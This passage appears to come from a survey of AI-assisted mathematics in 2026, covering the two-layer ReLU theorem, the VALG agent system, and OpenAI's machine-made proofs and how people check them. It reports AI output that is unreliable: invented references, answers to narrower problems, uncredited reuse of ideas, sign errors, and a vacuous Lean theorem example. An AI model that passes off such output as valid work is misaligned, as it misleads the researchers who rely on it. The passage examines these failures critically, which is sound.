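The next steps came from solving equations by computer, without any language model doing the mathematics. In July 2026, Rueß, Hertrich and colleagues started from a fixed family of two-layer building blocks in *Shallower ReLU Network Representations via Exact Linear Algebra*. Each block is the larger of two sums, and each sum adds up the same number of pairwise maxima such as max(x₁, x₄). They asked whether some weighted sum of these blocks equals the maximum of n numbers.

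Reordering the inputs does not change their maximum, so the researchers could average every block over all orderings and check the result only on sorted inputs, x₁ ≤ x₂ ≤ … ≤ xₙ. On sorted inputs, each pairwise maximum is the input with the higher index, and the result should be xₙ. All the bends in the blocks must therefore cancel, and the remaining linear part must equal xₙ. These conditions are linear equations for the unknown weights, and a computer can solve them in exact fractions.

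The equations had a solution for every n up to 12. For n = 6 the solution needs only four averaged blocks. For n = 12 it uses 16,536 of more than 12 million candidates. A separate program checked the solutions in exact arithmetic. n = 13 was too big for the available computers. As before, the small case improves the results for larger ones. The table shows how many inputs each method can handle.

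| Hidden layers | Pairing | Built from the five-input network (2025) | Built from the twelve-input network (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 12 |
| 3 | 8 | 11 | 72 |
| 4 | 16 | 29 | 432 |

In *Representing MAX functions using two-hidden-layer ReLU networks* (August 2026), Wang and Basu reported an independent search that reached eight inputs. They called it "completely open" whether any fixed number of layers is enough for all n. Rueß and colleagues conjectured that two layers always suffice, but in their 1 September revision they wrote that proving or disproving this was "out of reach with current techniques".

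Solutions with thousands of terms do not explain much, so people also looked for ones they could follow. In *A Hand-Checkable Proof That Two Hidden ReLU Layers Compute the Maximum*, Myrisiotis (2026) placed six inputs at the corners of a hexagon and used only the maxima along its edges and short diagonals. The resulting network has 17 gates in the first layer and 41 in the second. A computer search found the formula, but a person can check the proof by hand.

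About a month after the pessimistic revision, Florestan Brunck, Christoph Hertrich, Kilian Rueß, Jack Stade and Amir Yehudayoff proved in *Two ReLU Layers Is All You Need* (2026) that two hidden layers can compute the maximum of any number of inputs. By Wang and Sun's result, every ReLU network, however deep, therefore has an exact equivalent with two hidden layers. Two is the minimum, because one layer cannot compute the maximum of three numbers. Hertrich had helped pose the original conjecture.

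### How the proof works

The paper represents functions as shapes. A polytope is a solid with flat sides and no dents, such as a polygon in two dimensions or a pyramid in three. The distance a polytope extends in a direction x is a piecewise linear function of x. If the polytope's corners are the points (1, 0, …, 0), (0, 1, …, 0) and so on, this function is the maximum of x₁, …, xₙ. This polytope is called a simplex, and it is a triangle for three inputs and a tetrahedron for four.

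The operations in a network correspond to operations on shapes. Adding two functions corresponds to adding two polytopes, which means adding every point of one to every point of the other. Taking the larger of two functions corresponds to wrapping both polytopes in the smallest dent-free shape that contains them. One hidden layer can make line segments and add them up, which produces parallelograms and slanted boxes. A second layer can wrap two such shapes together. The paper uses only the simplest case, a slanted box wrapped together with a single point. The result is a pyramid with a box as its base, called a paramid in the paper. The output layer can use negative weights, so the network can subtract shapes as well as add them. The problem becomes how to build a simplex by adding and subtracting paramids.

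Two facts make this easier. Cutting a shape into pieces requires no extra layers, because the function of the whole is the sum of the pieces' functions, corrected for the overlaps, which are also polytopes. And leftover shapes with fewer dimensions than the simplex don't matter, because they correspond to maxima of fewer numbers, which an earlier step of the argument already handles.

One of the paper's two proofs uses direct counting. For three inputs, the simplex is a triangle. Enlarging it threefold and cutting it along three lines through its centre, each parallel to a side, gives three triangles the same size as the original and three parallelograms. Each parallelogram is a sum of two line segments, so it counts as a leftover, and only the triangles matter. Similarly, for n inputs, every piece is a sum of lower-dimensional shapes except for n copies of the original simplex.

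The proof then shows that a certain weighted combination of these pieces is also a combination of paramids with plus and minus signs. It does this by counting, with signs, the paramids that contain a given point in the enlarged simplex. The point's coordinates are treated as the steps of a walk towards a target height, and nearly all the walks cancel. The ones that survive, called thermostat walks in the paper, go up whenever they are below the target and down whenever they are above it. The number of survivors depends only on how many of the point's coordinates are positive, which also determines which piece the point lies in, so the two combinations agree. Adding everything up gives n! copies of the simplex (n! is the product of the whole numbers up to n), apart from a sign, and dividing by n! gives the maximum.

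The other proof builds the simplex up from its faces, using homological algebra, a branch of mathematics that studies, among other things, when a closed shell is the boundary of a solid. Given a recipe for every face of the simplex, the proof glues the recipes together into a shell of boxes. The next step is to determine whether more boxes can fill the shell. Sometimes they can't, because opposite faces of a box cancel if you ignore their positions. The faces of any shell that boxes can fill must therefore cancel in the same way, and those of the glued shell may not.

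A doubling trick removes the obstacle. Doubling the size of a pyramid with a k-dimensional base doubles its function, but the larger base divides into 2ᵏ copies of the old one. Subtracting the doubled shell from 2ᵏ copies of the original therefore cancels the bases, so boxes can fill the shell. The combination's function is still 2ᵏ − 2 times that of the original shell, and dividing by that number completes the step.

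### What the authors did and what the models did

Different groups of the authors began the two proofs separately. In both cases, the authors say they set the strategy and the models supplied crucial parts of the argument.

For the proof with shells, the authors represented networks as algebraic combinations of shapes, got from boxes to pyramids by adding a point, and used the fact that a shell determines its solid up to lower-dimensional pieces. They credit two OpenAI models, Sol 5.6 and Astra 6, with the doubling trick and with the proof that the obstacle it removes is the only one. The models also produced most of the published proof of another lemma, which the authors had already proved another way. The authors used the models throughout to check arguments and look for simplifications.

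For the counting proof, the authors proposed generalizing the way the five-input proof cuts a simplex into pyramids and borrowing ideas from the twelve-input search. Working interactively with them, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did calculations in small dimensions, found patterns in the solutions and proposed the concrete constructions behind the two main lemmas, one on cancelling the walks and the other on replacing the pieces with paramids.

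Opus 5.5, running in the coding agent Claude Code, also formalized the counting proof in Lean from a draft of the paper, "with minimal human intervention". The authors checked that the Lean definitions and statements matched the paper's. This takes little work for this theorem, since a reader needs to understand only weighted sums, ReLU and the maximum. The lack of Lean definitions, which stalled the student's 2024 plan, was not an obstacle here.

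The models did more than routine calculation. Without something like the doubling trick, the induction in the shell proof would stop at the first shell that boxes cannot fill. But people had already reduced the problem to the point where that trick was what they needed. The description of the models' role is also the authors' own, and it is hard for anyone to reconstruct who had which idea after weeks of conversation with a machine.

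It is harder to say how much time the models saved. Rueß and colleagues had asked language models to find patterns in their computed solutions and got nothing they could use. Weeks later a model found useful patterns in small cases. This may be because models had improved, because the authors had by then told the model to look for a division into pyramids, or both. Four of the five authors had also worked on the five-input network, and Rueß had led the search up to twelve. The last step took about a month, whereas the four years from the conjecture to its refutation produced mostly partial results in its favour. But there was no comparison team working without AI, and people who had just spent a year on the problem might have finished soon anyway.

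Before the models joined the project, people had chosen the question and stated it precisely by 2021, and the refutation of 2025 and the searches of 2026 had pointed to the right answer. AI sped up the proof and part of the checking. Kumar's critics never denied that a machine could help with a well-specified problem, and few questions about neural networks are as well specified as this one.

### Two further proofs

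Brunck and colleagues list two other proofs of the theorem as concurrent work, one by Surya Tallavarjula and Seyed Ali Rastegar and one by Jakob Zimmermann. Both use constructions similar to those in the counting proof, with a different analysis.

Zimmermann's proof is only loosely concurrent. Zimmermann (2026), in *Two Hidden Layers Suffice*, wrote that the proof by Brunck and colleagues had inspired him, and he described his own contribution as a simplification of their construction. His paper is therefore a useful check on the result but weak evidence that several people were about to find it independently. He found his results by searching for proofs in Lean with Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and he links his theorems to their Lean versions.

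The theorem seems secure. Lean has checked one of the proofs by Brunck and colleagues, and Zimmermann has a separate Lean proof for a different network. In the later paper *A Witnessing Duality for ReLU Network Depth*, Myrisiotis (2026) relies on the theorem and studies how much arithmetic a proof of it requires. Neither he nor Zimmermann reports an error in the original work.

### What the theorem means for real networks

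The theorem concerns exact computation with exact weights. The lower bound by Averkov, Hojny and Merkert implies that if n is larger than p² for a prime p, a two-layer network for n inputs must have some weight whose denominator is a multiple of p. Five inputs require an even denominator, which is why the formula for five contains a half. Ten inputs require a multiple of 3, and 26 require a multiple of 5 as well. But computers normally store weights as binary fractions, whose denominators are powers of two. For networks with such weights the old bound still holds, and computing the maximum of n numbers exactly takes at least ⌈log₃ n⌉ layers. A two-layer network with its weights rounded to binary fractions would only approximate the maximum.

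Width is a bigger practical obstacle. According to Zimmermann, the recursive construction of Brunck and colleagues needs a second layer whose width grows like 2 to the power n², up to a constant factor in the exponent. He reduced the exponent to the order of n log n, but the width is still enormous. For six inputs, his formula gives 315,872 gates in the second layer, compared with 41 in Myrisiotis's hexagon network. For twelve inputs, it gives about 4.6 quadrillion, while the pairing method needs four hidden layers and fewer than forty gates. Zimmermann also acknowledges that computing the explicit weights of his network is infeasible for large n.

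Much smaller two-layer networks may exist, because the lower bound that Rueß and colleagues cite grows only with the square of n, far below the size of the known constructions. Myrisiotis points out that no one has shown, for any of the three known constructions, that the description of the network, including every digit of its weights, grows only polynomially with n. He does get descriptions of polynomial length if he allows on the order of log n / log log n layers. Computing the maximum is also only the first step in converting an arbitrary network, whose function must then be written as a sum of maxima. The best bound known to Bakaev and colleagues allows roughly pⁿ⁺¹ of them, where p is the number of distinct linear pieces. So rewriting a deep network with two layers would not make it easier to understand. The theorem also doesn't cover the chat assistants that worry alignment researchers,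 because they contain attention, which multiplies signals together and so is not piecewise linear.

Even a small, exact two-layer network would not help answer the alignment question. The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but not which weights gradient descent will find. It therefore does not address the coin question of which of two rules a network will learn when it could represent either.

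The result does help theorists who want to explain why deep networks work so well. It rules out the explanation that deep ReLU networks can compute functions that shallow ones can't, so the advantage must come from somewhere else. Brunck and colleagues mention two lines of research that look for it, one on how many gates additional layers save and one on whether deeper networks are easier to train. The training question is much closer to what alignment researchers need to know, but it has no single clean conjecture for an AI to try to settle.

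## An AI agent on nine open subproblems in learning theory

AI systems received the ReLU depth question as a precise conjecture, but most open questions in learning theory, the mathematics of what algorithms can learn from data, are less precise. A theorist must choose what to assume about the data, the algorithm and the measure of error, and one convenient choice can make a theorem easy to prove but pointless. In *VALG*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) present a system of AI agents that makes these choices and writes the proofs. They ran it on nine subproblems from five open problems posed at the 2026 Conference on Learning Theory (COLT).

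### From a question to a proof

VALG has two workflows, one that turns a question into an exact statement and one that tries to prove the statement. In the formulation workflow, one agent surveys the literature and another chooses up to three research directions, each a rough description of what to prove, about which models and data, and for which algorithm. For each direction, a third agent proposes a specific result and a reason it might hold. Another agent then writes the notation, the assumptions and exactly one goal in ordinary mathematical language. This "theorem contract" stays fixed while other agents work on the proof.

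People can approve, edit or reject the output of each step in this workflow, or leave the system on autopilot, which approves by default. Zhang and colleagues put the human checkpoints in this workflow because judging whether a question is worth asking is open-ended, while agents can check a proof against a fixed contract. Bowkis and colleagues would call the first job fuzzy and the second crisp.

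An early version of the system wrote each proof in one go, and the proofs were too compact to review. The current version first plans the proof as an acyclic graph of claims, which leads from the assumptions through intermediate lemmas to the theorem. Each claim lists what it may use and what later claims need from it. One agent checks the whole plan before any lemma has a proof, because a plan can look coherent even when one lemma bounds a simplified proxy for the quantity that the next lemma needs. Separate agents then prove the lemmas one at a time, and a last agent assembles the paper.

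A different agent reviews each step, so no agent approves its own output. Four agents then review the assembled proof for missing dependencies, invalid derivations, misused citations and failures in extreme cases, and a fifth combines their verdicts.

When work fails review, the reviewer must identify the smallest part that needs repair. If a derivation is wrong, an agent rewrites that lemma. If the lemmas don't fit together, an agent redraws the graph. If the statement is the problem, the system opens a new variant of the theorem. Each level allows a limited number of retries, and when these run out the failure moves up a level. So the system may change a theorem because one of its lemmas is true but hard to prove. Human researchers also retreat to easier statements, but this rule pushes every run towards statements the model can prove.

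As a safeguard, VALG records how each new statement relates to the original question, which other systems often don't do. Zhang and colleagues cite a collection of 14,056 research questions on which models repeatedly invented references or answered a narrower problem than the one posed.

### What the nine runs produced

The system opened 25 branches, and 22 of them ended in a finished theorem. Of the other three, two ended when the system had no approaches left to try, and a person stopped the third. The finished branches took between 8 and 91 hours each, with a median of about 20. The table gives the top-ranked branch for each subproblem.

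| Question | Result of the top-ranked branch | Hours | Progress (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How few spare terms are enough to decompose a tensor? | Special case: nearly perpendicular, evenly weighted terms | 76 | 6.5 |
| Does tensor decomposition fail with too few spare terms? | Conditional theorem | 11 | 3 |
| Can one-bit questions fixed in advance estimate a mean as well as adaptive ones? | Yes, in full scope | 9 | 10 |
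| Can linear models match networks that learn under every input distribution? | Special case: two layers, odd targets, tiny error | 12 | 5.25 |
| The same question for learners that see only approximate averages | Conditional theorem | 8 | 3 |
| What decides how many examples a privacy-preserving learner needs? | Special case: products of simple classes | 48 | 6.5 |
| Can privacy be extremely costly for some classes? | A much weaker lower bound | 25 | 5.5 |
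| When do random polynomials avoid crowding their roots together? | A sufficient condition only | 24 | 7 |
| Which normalization prevents crowding for a wider family of functions? | One that works | 30 | 10 |

AI agents also gave the scores. A theorem earns up to four points for meeting the original target, up to three for improving on what was known and up to three for removing the main difficulty. A theorem that assumes a central unresolved property can't score above three. Zhang and colleagues describe the human check as a rough audit and write that more experts, especially the people who posed the problems, may need to verify the proofs. They call two subproblems "fully solved" in one place, but in the abstract they use a safer description, "internally finalized theorem candidates".

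Some of the partial results are far from the original question. On privacy, the theorists asked for a class C on which a private learner needs on the order of log |C| examples. VALG's theorem concerns classes with at least Nᵏ members, so the target is at least k log N, but the theorem proves only k log\* N. The function log\* N is the number of times you take the logarithm of N before reaching 1, which is at most 5 for every N up to 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶.

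The last row scored 10, but the question asked only for *some* suitable normalization. The functions are sums of fixed building blocks with random coefficients. For the blocks 1 and θ/δ, with coefficients uniform between −1 and 1, the chance of a root between 0 and ε is ε/(4δ) when ε is at most δ. The theorists want to bound the ratio of this chance to the interval's length, but here that ratio is 1/(4δ), which grows without limit as δ shrinks. VALG's normalization makes one block constant and bounds the ingredients of the others, so that the theorem gives a finite bound. Whether every family of this kind can be put in that form without too much loss remains open, so an expert might not agree that the answer deserves full marks.

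### A theorem that assumes the hard part

A tensor is a table of numbers with three indices. Suppose a tensor T is the sum of r simple tensors, each made from three lists a, b and c, with entry aₚb_qcₛ in position (p, q, s). To recover the lists, an algorithm starts with k random triples of lists and adjusts them to reduce the squared error between the tensor they produce and T. Alternating least squares (ALS) holds two sets of lists fixed, solves for the third, and repeats this for each set in turn. Setting k above r should make the algorithm less likely to get stuck.

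One of the COLT questions is whether iterative methods can still fail when given a few extra triples. The goal is to find a fixed c > 0 such that, whenever k is between r and r¹⁺ᶜ, ALS, gradient descent or another iterative method ends with a positive error with constant probability. The problem adds a little random noise to the true lists to rule out rare special cases.

In suitable coordinates, the target becomes a tensor D with r ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its length is √r. At every step, the current k triples span a space, and the algorithm's fit is a point in that space. If D lies outside it, the fit must be wrong. VALG's top-ranked theorem assumes that:

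1. At the start, D is at least δ√r away from the space.
2. Over the whole run, the space turns by a total of at most L, where L is less than δ/4.
3. The fit moves a finite total distance.
4. The noise shifts the target by at most ζ√r, where ζ is less than δ/4, and the size of T stays within a fixed multiple of √r.

The rest of the proof is mostly the triangle inequality. The gap starts at δ√r. The turning of the space can close at most L√r of it and the noise at most ζ√r, so at least (δ − L − ζ)√r remains. With δ = 0.4 and L = ζ = 0.08, the gap never falls below 0.24√r. Converting back to the original coordinates shrinks this bound by a constant factor but can't make it zero. The third assumption ensures that the error converges to a limit, which must therefore be positive.

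But ALS learns by turning that space, and the second assumption, that the space hardly turns, is most of what must be proved to solve the open problem. If ALS found the exact decomposition every time, the four assumptions would never hold together, and the theorem would still be true. Zhang and colleagues say they still lack a proof that the assumptions hold with some fixed positive probability. Even that proof would cover only a modified ALS that moves halfway to each solution, on well-behaved tensors of very high dimension.

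The other two branches on this question reached the same obstacle. One studied gradient descent and proved that the starting conditions hold with probability above 1 − 1/r¹⁰, but still had to assume that the training path is short. It also used a step size of (nkr)⁻¹², where n is the length of the lists. With n = 10,000, k = 11 and r = 10, that is less than 10⁻⁷².

The remaining branch proved its theorem without any assumption about the path, but only by changing the algorithm. The changed algorithm keeps one set of lists within the space spanned by its random starting values, which has at most an eighth of the available dimensions. With probability at least 1/4, the algorithm then cannot fit three quarters of the tensor's squared length. The scoring agent gave this theorem 2.25, a lower score than it gave the conditional one.

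Conditional theorems are normal in mathematics and can be valuable when the condition is simpler than the conclusion or when people have separate reasons to believe the condition. But here the condition restates the difficulty. The honesty theorem for debate has a milder form of this weakness, because it assumes that training converges.

The questions about neural networks also got only partial answers. Feldman, Kamath and Srebro had asked whether a class of functions that gradient descent on a network can learn under every input distribution must also be learnable by a linear model with a fixed set of features. VALG's best answer covers only two-layer ReLU networks without constant terms, and targets that change sign when the input does. It also requires an error below 1/(2(n + 1)), where n here is the number of inputs. For 100 inputs that is about half a percent, whereas the question allows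 any error below 25 percent.

The proof uses the identity ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, so f(x) − f(−x) is a weighted sum of the inputs. For such targets, this is the only part of the network that matters, so the restrictions reduce the network to a linear model. Another branch instead assumes that no gate switches on or off during training. This is an extreme version of the lazy regime, in which a network is already a linear model with fixed features.

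### A theorem without extra assumptions

The one-bit problem, posed by Lau and Scarlett, has a different character. Suppose that each of many sensors measures a random quantity once and can send back a single bit, the answer to a yes/no question about its measurement. The mean lies between −λ and λ, and the typical spread is at most σ. A learner who can choose each question after seeing earlier answers can find the mean to within ε, with failure probability δ, from about

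log(λ/σ) + (σ²/ε²) log(1/δ)

sensors, up to a constant factor and for distributions without very heavy tails. The learner finds the right neighbourhood first and then asks about it in detail. Lau and Scarlett asked whether the same number is enough if the learner must fix every question in advance, before knowing where to look.

VALG's protocols divide the sensors into two groups beforehand. One group locates the mean to within a few σ, using a method that Lau and Scarlett had already published. In one of the protocols, each sensor in the other group rounds its measurement to a grid with spacing h and to a grid with spacing 2h, then reports whether the difference exceeds a random threshold. Different sensors use h, 2h, 4h and so on as the smaller spacing, so when the differences are added, the intermediate roundings cancel, leaving the finest rounding minus the coarsest.

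Because a grid covers the whole line, these questions are useful wherever the mean is. The protocol randomly assigns each grid one of four offsets. After all the bits arrive, the decoder chooses the offset that puts the rough location near the middle of a grid cell and ignores sensors with other offsets. Both of a sensor's grids must match, so the decoder discards on average 15 of every 16 bits in this group, which is only a constant-factor loss. The rough location affects only the decoding, so no question depends on an earlier answer.

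The theorem covers the same distributions, error measure and rate as the question. Two branches reached this full scope, one in 9 hours and the other in 13. They used different designs, and each succeeded with its first idea.

I think the contrast with the tensor problem comes from what the prover may choose.

 

Any working protocol would solve the one-bit problem, so the prover can design one that is easy to analyse. The ReLU depth question was similar, since any suitable weights would settle it. The tensor problem is harder because it is about how particular algorithms behave, and the prover cannot change them. Alignment researchers' questions about gradient descent are of this type too.

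### Three other open questions

People with ordinary access to a strong model have also settled questions in learning theory. Sellke and Yin (2025), in *On Learning-Curve Monotonicity for Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, took up a question from 2019 about whether more data always helps on average. Suppose the data come from a bell curve with mean zero and unknown variance, and the learner estimates the variance as the average of the squared observations. The expected extra loss on new data, after n observations, is

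½[ψ(t) − ln t + 1/(t − 1)], with t = n/2,

where ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. The loss is infinite for n = 1 and 2, then about 0.82 for n = 3, 0.36 for n = 4 and 0.07 for n = 10. To show that it always falls, one takes the derivative with respect to t, which is ½[ψ′(t) − 1/t − 1/(t − 1)²]. Since ψ′(t) is less than 1/t + 1/t², the derivative is less than ½[1/t² − 1/(t − 1)²], which is negative.

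An unreleased version of GPT-5.2 Pro found the proof. Sellke and Yin had asked only about this one-dimensional case, but the model returned a proof for any number of dimensions. The public version then proved the same theorem on its first attempt and reproduced the paper's other core results with three short follow-up prompts. Sellke and Yin supplied no proof ideas. They checked the arguments and found one mistake, a reversed inequality that did not affect the rest of the argument. The proof is short, which suggests that few experts had tried hard to find it, so the case is better evidence of what AI can do on neglected questions than on difficult ones.

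Das, Froese and colleagues (2026) answered a question from COLT 2025 in *Parameterized Complexity of L_p-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks*. An input-convex network has no negative weights after its first layer, so its output is a convex function. Its Lipschitz constant measures how much the output can change when the input changes slightly, which matters for robustness. For two-layer networks of this kind, computing the constant amounts to finding the point farthest from the origin in one of the slanted boxes from the ReLU depth proof. Known exact methods check essentially every corner of the box, and the number of corners grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

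Das and colleagues proved that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no method does essentially better for most ways of measuring distance. Their proof encodes a known hard problem, finding k mutually connected nodes of different colours in a graph, as a box in 2k dimensions. Points on a circle represent the nodes, and each connection makes the box reach slightly farther in the corresponding direction. Language models found the first versions of both proofs in the paper from fairly basic prompts. At least three other groups proved the central case around the same time, one of them with an automated pipeline. All the proofs use points on a circle.

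People came up with the conjecture in *Benign population landscapes do not transfer to empirical risk minimization* (Wang, Díaz and Jiang, 2026). Theorists often explain why training succeeds by showing that the average loss over infinite data has no bad local minima, then arguing that the same is true for a large finite sample. The second step works for smooth losses. Jiang had failed to prove it for a loss with kinks, and the authors began to suspect that it was false in that case.

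Their simplest example is the loss −t² + a|t|, where a is the average of n random numbers with mean zero. With infinite data, a is zero and t = 0 is a local maximum. With any finite sample, a is positive half the time, and then t = 0 is a local minimum at the bottom of a small dip. More data makes the dip smaller but no less likely. For the actual problem of recovering a signal from squared measurements, they proved that in any fixed dimension of at least 4, the probability of a bad local minimum stays above 0.136 as the sample grows. In their experiments, a standard training method still usually found the signal once there were enough measurements. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that training fails, but it rules out one explanation for why training works, which is that large samples eliminate bad local minima.

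Jiang proved two of the supporting results in 2021, and the conjecture remained unpublished. In August 2026 the authors asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol to test it numerically, and the results convinced them it was true. The model proposed counting bad minima in a thin tube around the saddle points of the infinite-data loss. The first argument gave a probability that shrank to zero. A setup with separate instances of the model as prover and verifier then produced the stronger bound, which the authors had not expected.

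### Which stages sped up

The clearest speedup was in proving theorems. VALG's branches took hours or days, and the conjecture of Wang and colleagues, open for five years, was proved in weeks. None of these cases has a control group, but luck is unlikely to explain all of the speedup.

People still chose the questions, and COLT's open-problem papers had already done much of the formulation by stating exact targets. VALG can reformulate a question without help, and it tried 72 ideas across its 25 branches. But every branch that fully matched its question did so with its first idea, and none that moved on to another idea scored above 6.5. Reformulating gave VALG something it could prove, and sometimes clarified what was missing, but it never led to a full answer to the original question. Wang and colleagues got more from the model at this stage because they used numerical tests to decide which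 version of their question to pursue.

Checking proofs now takes up much of the time. Two groups had their first proofs for the input-convex paper in May 2026, worked on them separately in June, and joined forces in July, by which time the automated pipeline's proof was public. Das and colleagues found gaps and flaws in the models' proofs, along with ideas from earlier papers that the models had failed to identify. Further prompting did not make the arguments clearer. Zhang and colleagues similarly complain that AI-written proofs overuse notation and hide the main argument, which makes them much more work for experts to verify.

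Proof assistants could take over part of this work if they had the necessary definitions. AI4SLT, a Lean library that a separate team built in 2026, supplies some of them. People designed the proof strategies, and AI helped write the Lean code. The library covers tools for bounding errors on new data, including Dudley's entropy integral, which bounds the largest value of a random process by counting how many small balls cover its index set. Zhang and colleagues say that existing formalization tools are often incomplete or cumbersome for the mathematics that learning theory needs. They also say that formalizing the material exposed unstated assumptions and omitted steps in standard presentations. This is a reason to machine-check even textbook proofs, and a stronger reason to check proofs that no person has read closely.

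Lean would not have caught the problem with the tensor theorem, however, because the four assumptions are part of the statement.

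## OpenAI's 2026 mathematics releases and the work of checking them

People can still inspect VALG's nine runs one at a time. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI published too much machine-made mathematics to check that way. Most of it is pure mathematics and theoretical computer science, not deep learning theory. But it is the best evidence so far on the objection that someone must verify what the machines produce, because deep learning theorists would face the same volume of papers if Kumar's proof oracle arrived.

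### From ten results to 722 manuscripts

On 1 August, OpenAI announced the first batch of results, on ten long-standing open problems, in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Liu, a Stanford mathematician who also builds AI tools for proving and checking theorems, writes in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) that all ten came with Lean proofs. But experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. OpenAI had at first claimed that nobody had made progress on the main results for at least a decade. Proof assistants can't catch this kind of fault because they check only whether a proof is valid.

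The Navier–Stokes proof followed on 8 September. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid moves:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = νΔu − ∇p + f, with ∇·u = 0.

Here u is the velocity at each point, p the pressure, ν the viscosity and f any outside force. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars to whoever settles whether a smooth motion in three dimensions can break down in finite time, with speeds growing without limit. The official problem has four versions. In A and B, no force acts and the motion always stays smooth. In C and D, some smooth force makes it break down. OpenAI's paper, *Finite time blowup for Navier–Stokes*, constructs a flow that starts from rest and breaks down, which establishes C and D. This answers the official question but leaves open whether a flow can break down when no force acts.

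OpenAI described how it found its Navier–Stokes proof in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). On 1 September its researchers heard a rumor that someone had solved two of the Clay problems, and they set an unreleased model to work on all the open ones. They gave different versions of each question to separate groups of agents. Nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem, about fluids with no viscosity and no outside force, in about 50 hours. The researchers then moved agents to Navier–Stokes, gave them that solution, and used Codex to pass useful ideas between groups. A group of about 10,000 agents had a proof 88 hours after the start. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalize and verify it in Lean. The formalization is about 230,000 lines long by Liu's count.

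The rumor concerned Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University. Science News' *AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy* reports that they had solved the problem for fluids without viscosity but with an outside force. People chose the problem for the agents, supplied its variants and moved ideas around, but people can't review how the agents found the proof. The agents on Navier–Stokes wrote about 130 billion tokens (a token is roughly a word), and a person reading 250 a minute, day and night, would need almost a thousand years to read them.

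On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results, and listed no human authors. Its model had tried about 4,000 problems, so if each family answers one of them, it succeeded on about one in eleven. According to the blogger Zvi (2026), the model used an average of three hours' worth of computing per solution found, mostly from a single prompt. The claimed results include a method for multiplying large n × n matrices in about n^2.25 steps, where the previous record was about n^2.37, and a weakened form of the Riemann hypothesis.

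Liu reports that about half of the manuscripts were unverified at release. Within days OpenAI withdrew three for a sign error and revised fourteen others. The three withdrawn manuscripts came from a group without Lean proofs, according to Zvi. The seventeen corrections affected about 2 percent of the 722 papers, but they include only errors found in the first few days.

OpenAI made three more claims on 26 October. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) describes a proof of the Kakeya conjecture, about sets that contain a needle pointing in every direction, and a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which limits how fast any algorithm can solve certain problems. OpenAI released the model's output for both. It also announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, the framework behind modern particle physics, has a sound mathematical footing. This is related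 to another Clay problem, which also asks for a proof of a "mass gap", roughly that the lightest particle in the theory has positive mass. OpenAI is withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do. The committee wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it, so other mathematicians cannot check it yet.

OpenAI is no longer the only source of such claims. Liu reports two more from 20 November. One is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude and released as a Lean formalization of reportedly 17 million lines, with a short note instead of a paper. The other, by Alpöge and Buckmaster, is a heavily AI-assisted proof that Navier–Stokes can break down with no outside force. When Liu wrote, nobody had checked this proof independently, and its numerical part was not public.

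### Three separate checks

If an AI system gives a theorist a new theorem about neural networks and a Lean proof of it, the theorist has to check whether the proof is valid, whether the formal statement matches the claim in the paper, and whether the theorem's assumptions describe real networks.

Lean can check a proof's validity almost completely, however long the proof is. It can also list the axioms that a proof uses, which exposes any axiom the prover has slipped in and any use of "sorry", the keyword that makes Lean accept a claim without proof. So nobody has to read the 230,000 lines. The set theorist Asaf Karagila refused to read a Lean proof that ChatGPT had written for another OpenAI preprint, and explains in *Blog posts from 2026* (Karagila, 2026) why he does not trust Lean code from AI. He can reasonably skip the proof if Lean's kernel accepts it, but he would still have to read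 the statement, because the kernel doesn't check whether a statement means what its author intended.

A toy theorem shows how this can go wrong. Take the loss L(w) = w²/2, which has a single weight. Its gradient is w, so each step of gradient descent replaces w with (1 − η)w. For any learning rate η between 0 and 1 the weight shrinks towards the minimum at zero. With η = ½, ten steps make it 1,024 times smaller. Now suppose an AI system formalizes this claim as follows:

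```lean
theorem reaches_minimum (Converges : ℕ → Prop) (η : ℕ)
    (h₀ : 0 < η) (h₁ : η < 1) : Converges η := by
  exfalso
  omega
```

The first two lines state that every η greater than 0 and less than 1 has the property "Converges". The last two lines are the proof, and Lean accepts it. The flaw is the symbol ℕ, which declares η to be a whole number. No whole number lies between 0 and 1, so the two conditions contradict each other, and anything follows from a contradiction. The command "exfalso" tells Lean to look for a contradiction, and "omega" finds it. The proof never uses gradient descent or the definition of "Converges". The same two commands would also prove "η does not converge".

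Mathematicians call such a theorem vacuous. To guard against this, a checker can ask for an example that satisfies all the conditions or try to prove the opposite conclusion from the same conditions. An AI prover can do either quickly. Here the slip is visible in the statement, but in a large library it might be in a definition several files away.

Similarly, Version C of the Navier–Stokes problem requires the outside force to be smooth. If a formal statement left this out, the theorem could be proved easily by choosing a force that becomes infinite at some moment. No smooth motion could satisfy the equation, because every other term in it would be smooth and the force would not. The kernel would accept this proof, even though it has nothing to do with how fluids behave. According to OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler*, the Lean repository for the proof, the formal theorems require smooth forcing.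 A mathematician who wants to rely on them has to confirm this in the Lean definitions, which means reading only a tiny part of the code.

A theorem can also become vacuous after publication. Theorists often assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis to prove that a problem is hard, including for results like the one by Das and colleagues on input-convex networks. If OpenAI's disproof of the hypothesis holds, these theorems will remain true and the Lean proofs will still compile, but they will no longer show that anything is hard.

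### The Navier–Stokes code does not match the paper

OpenAI describes its repository as containing formalizations of the results in its papers. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the Lean code with the Navier–Stokes paper and found that the two differ in some intermediate claims and in how they prove them.

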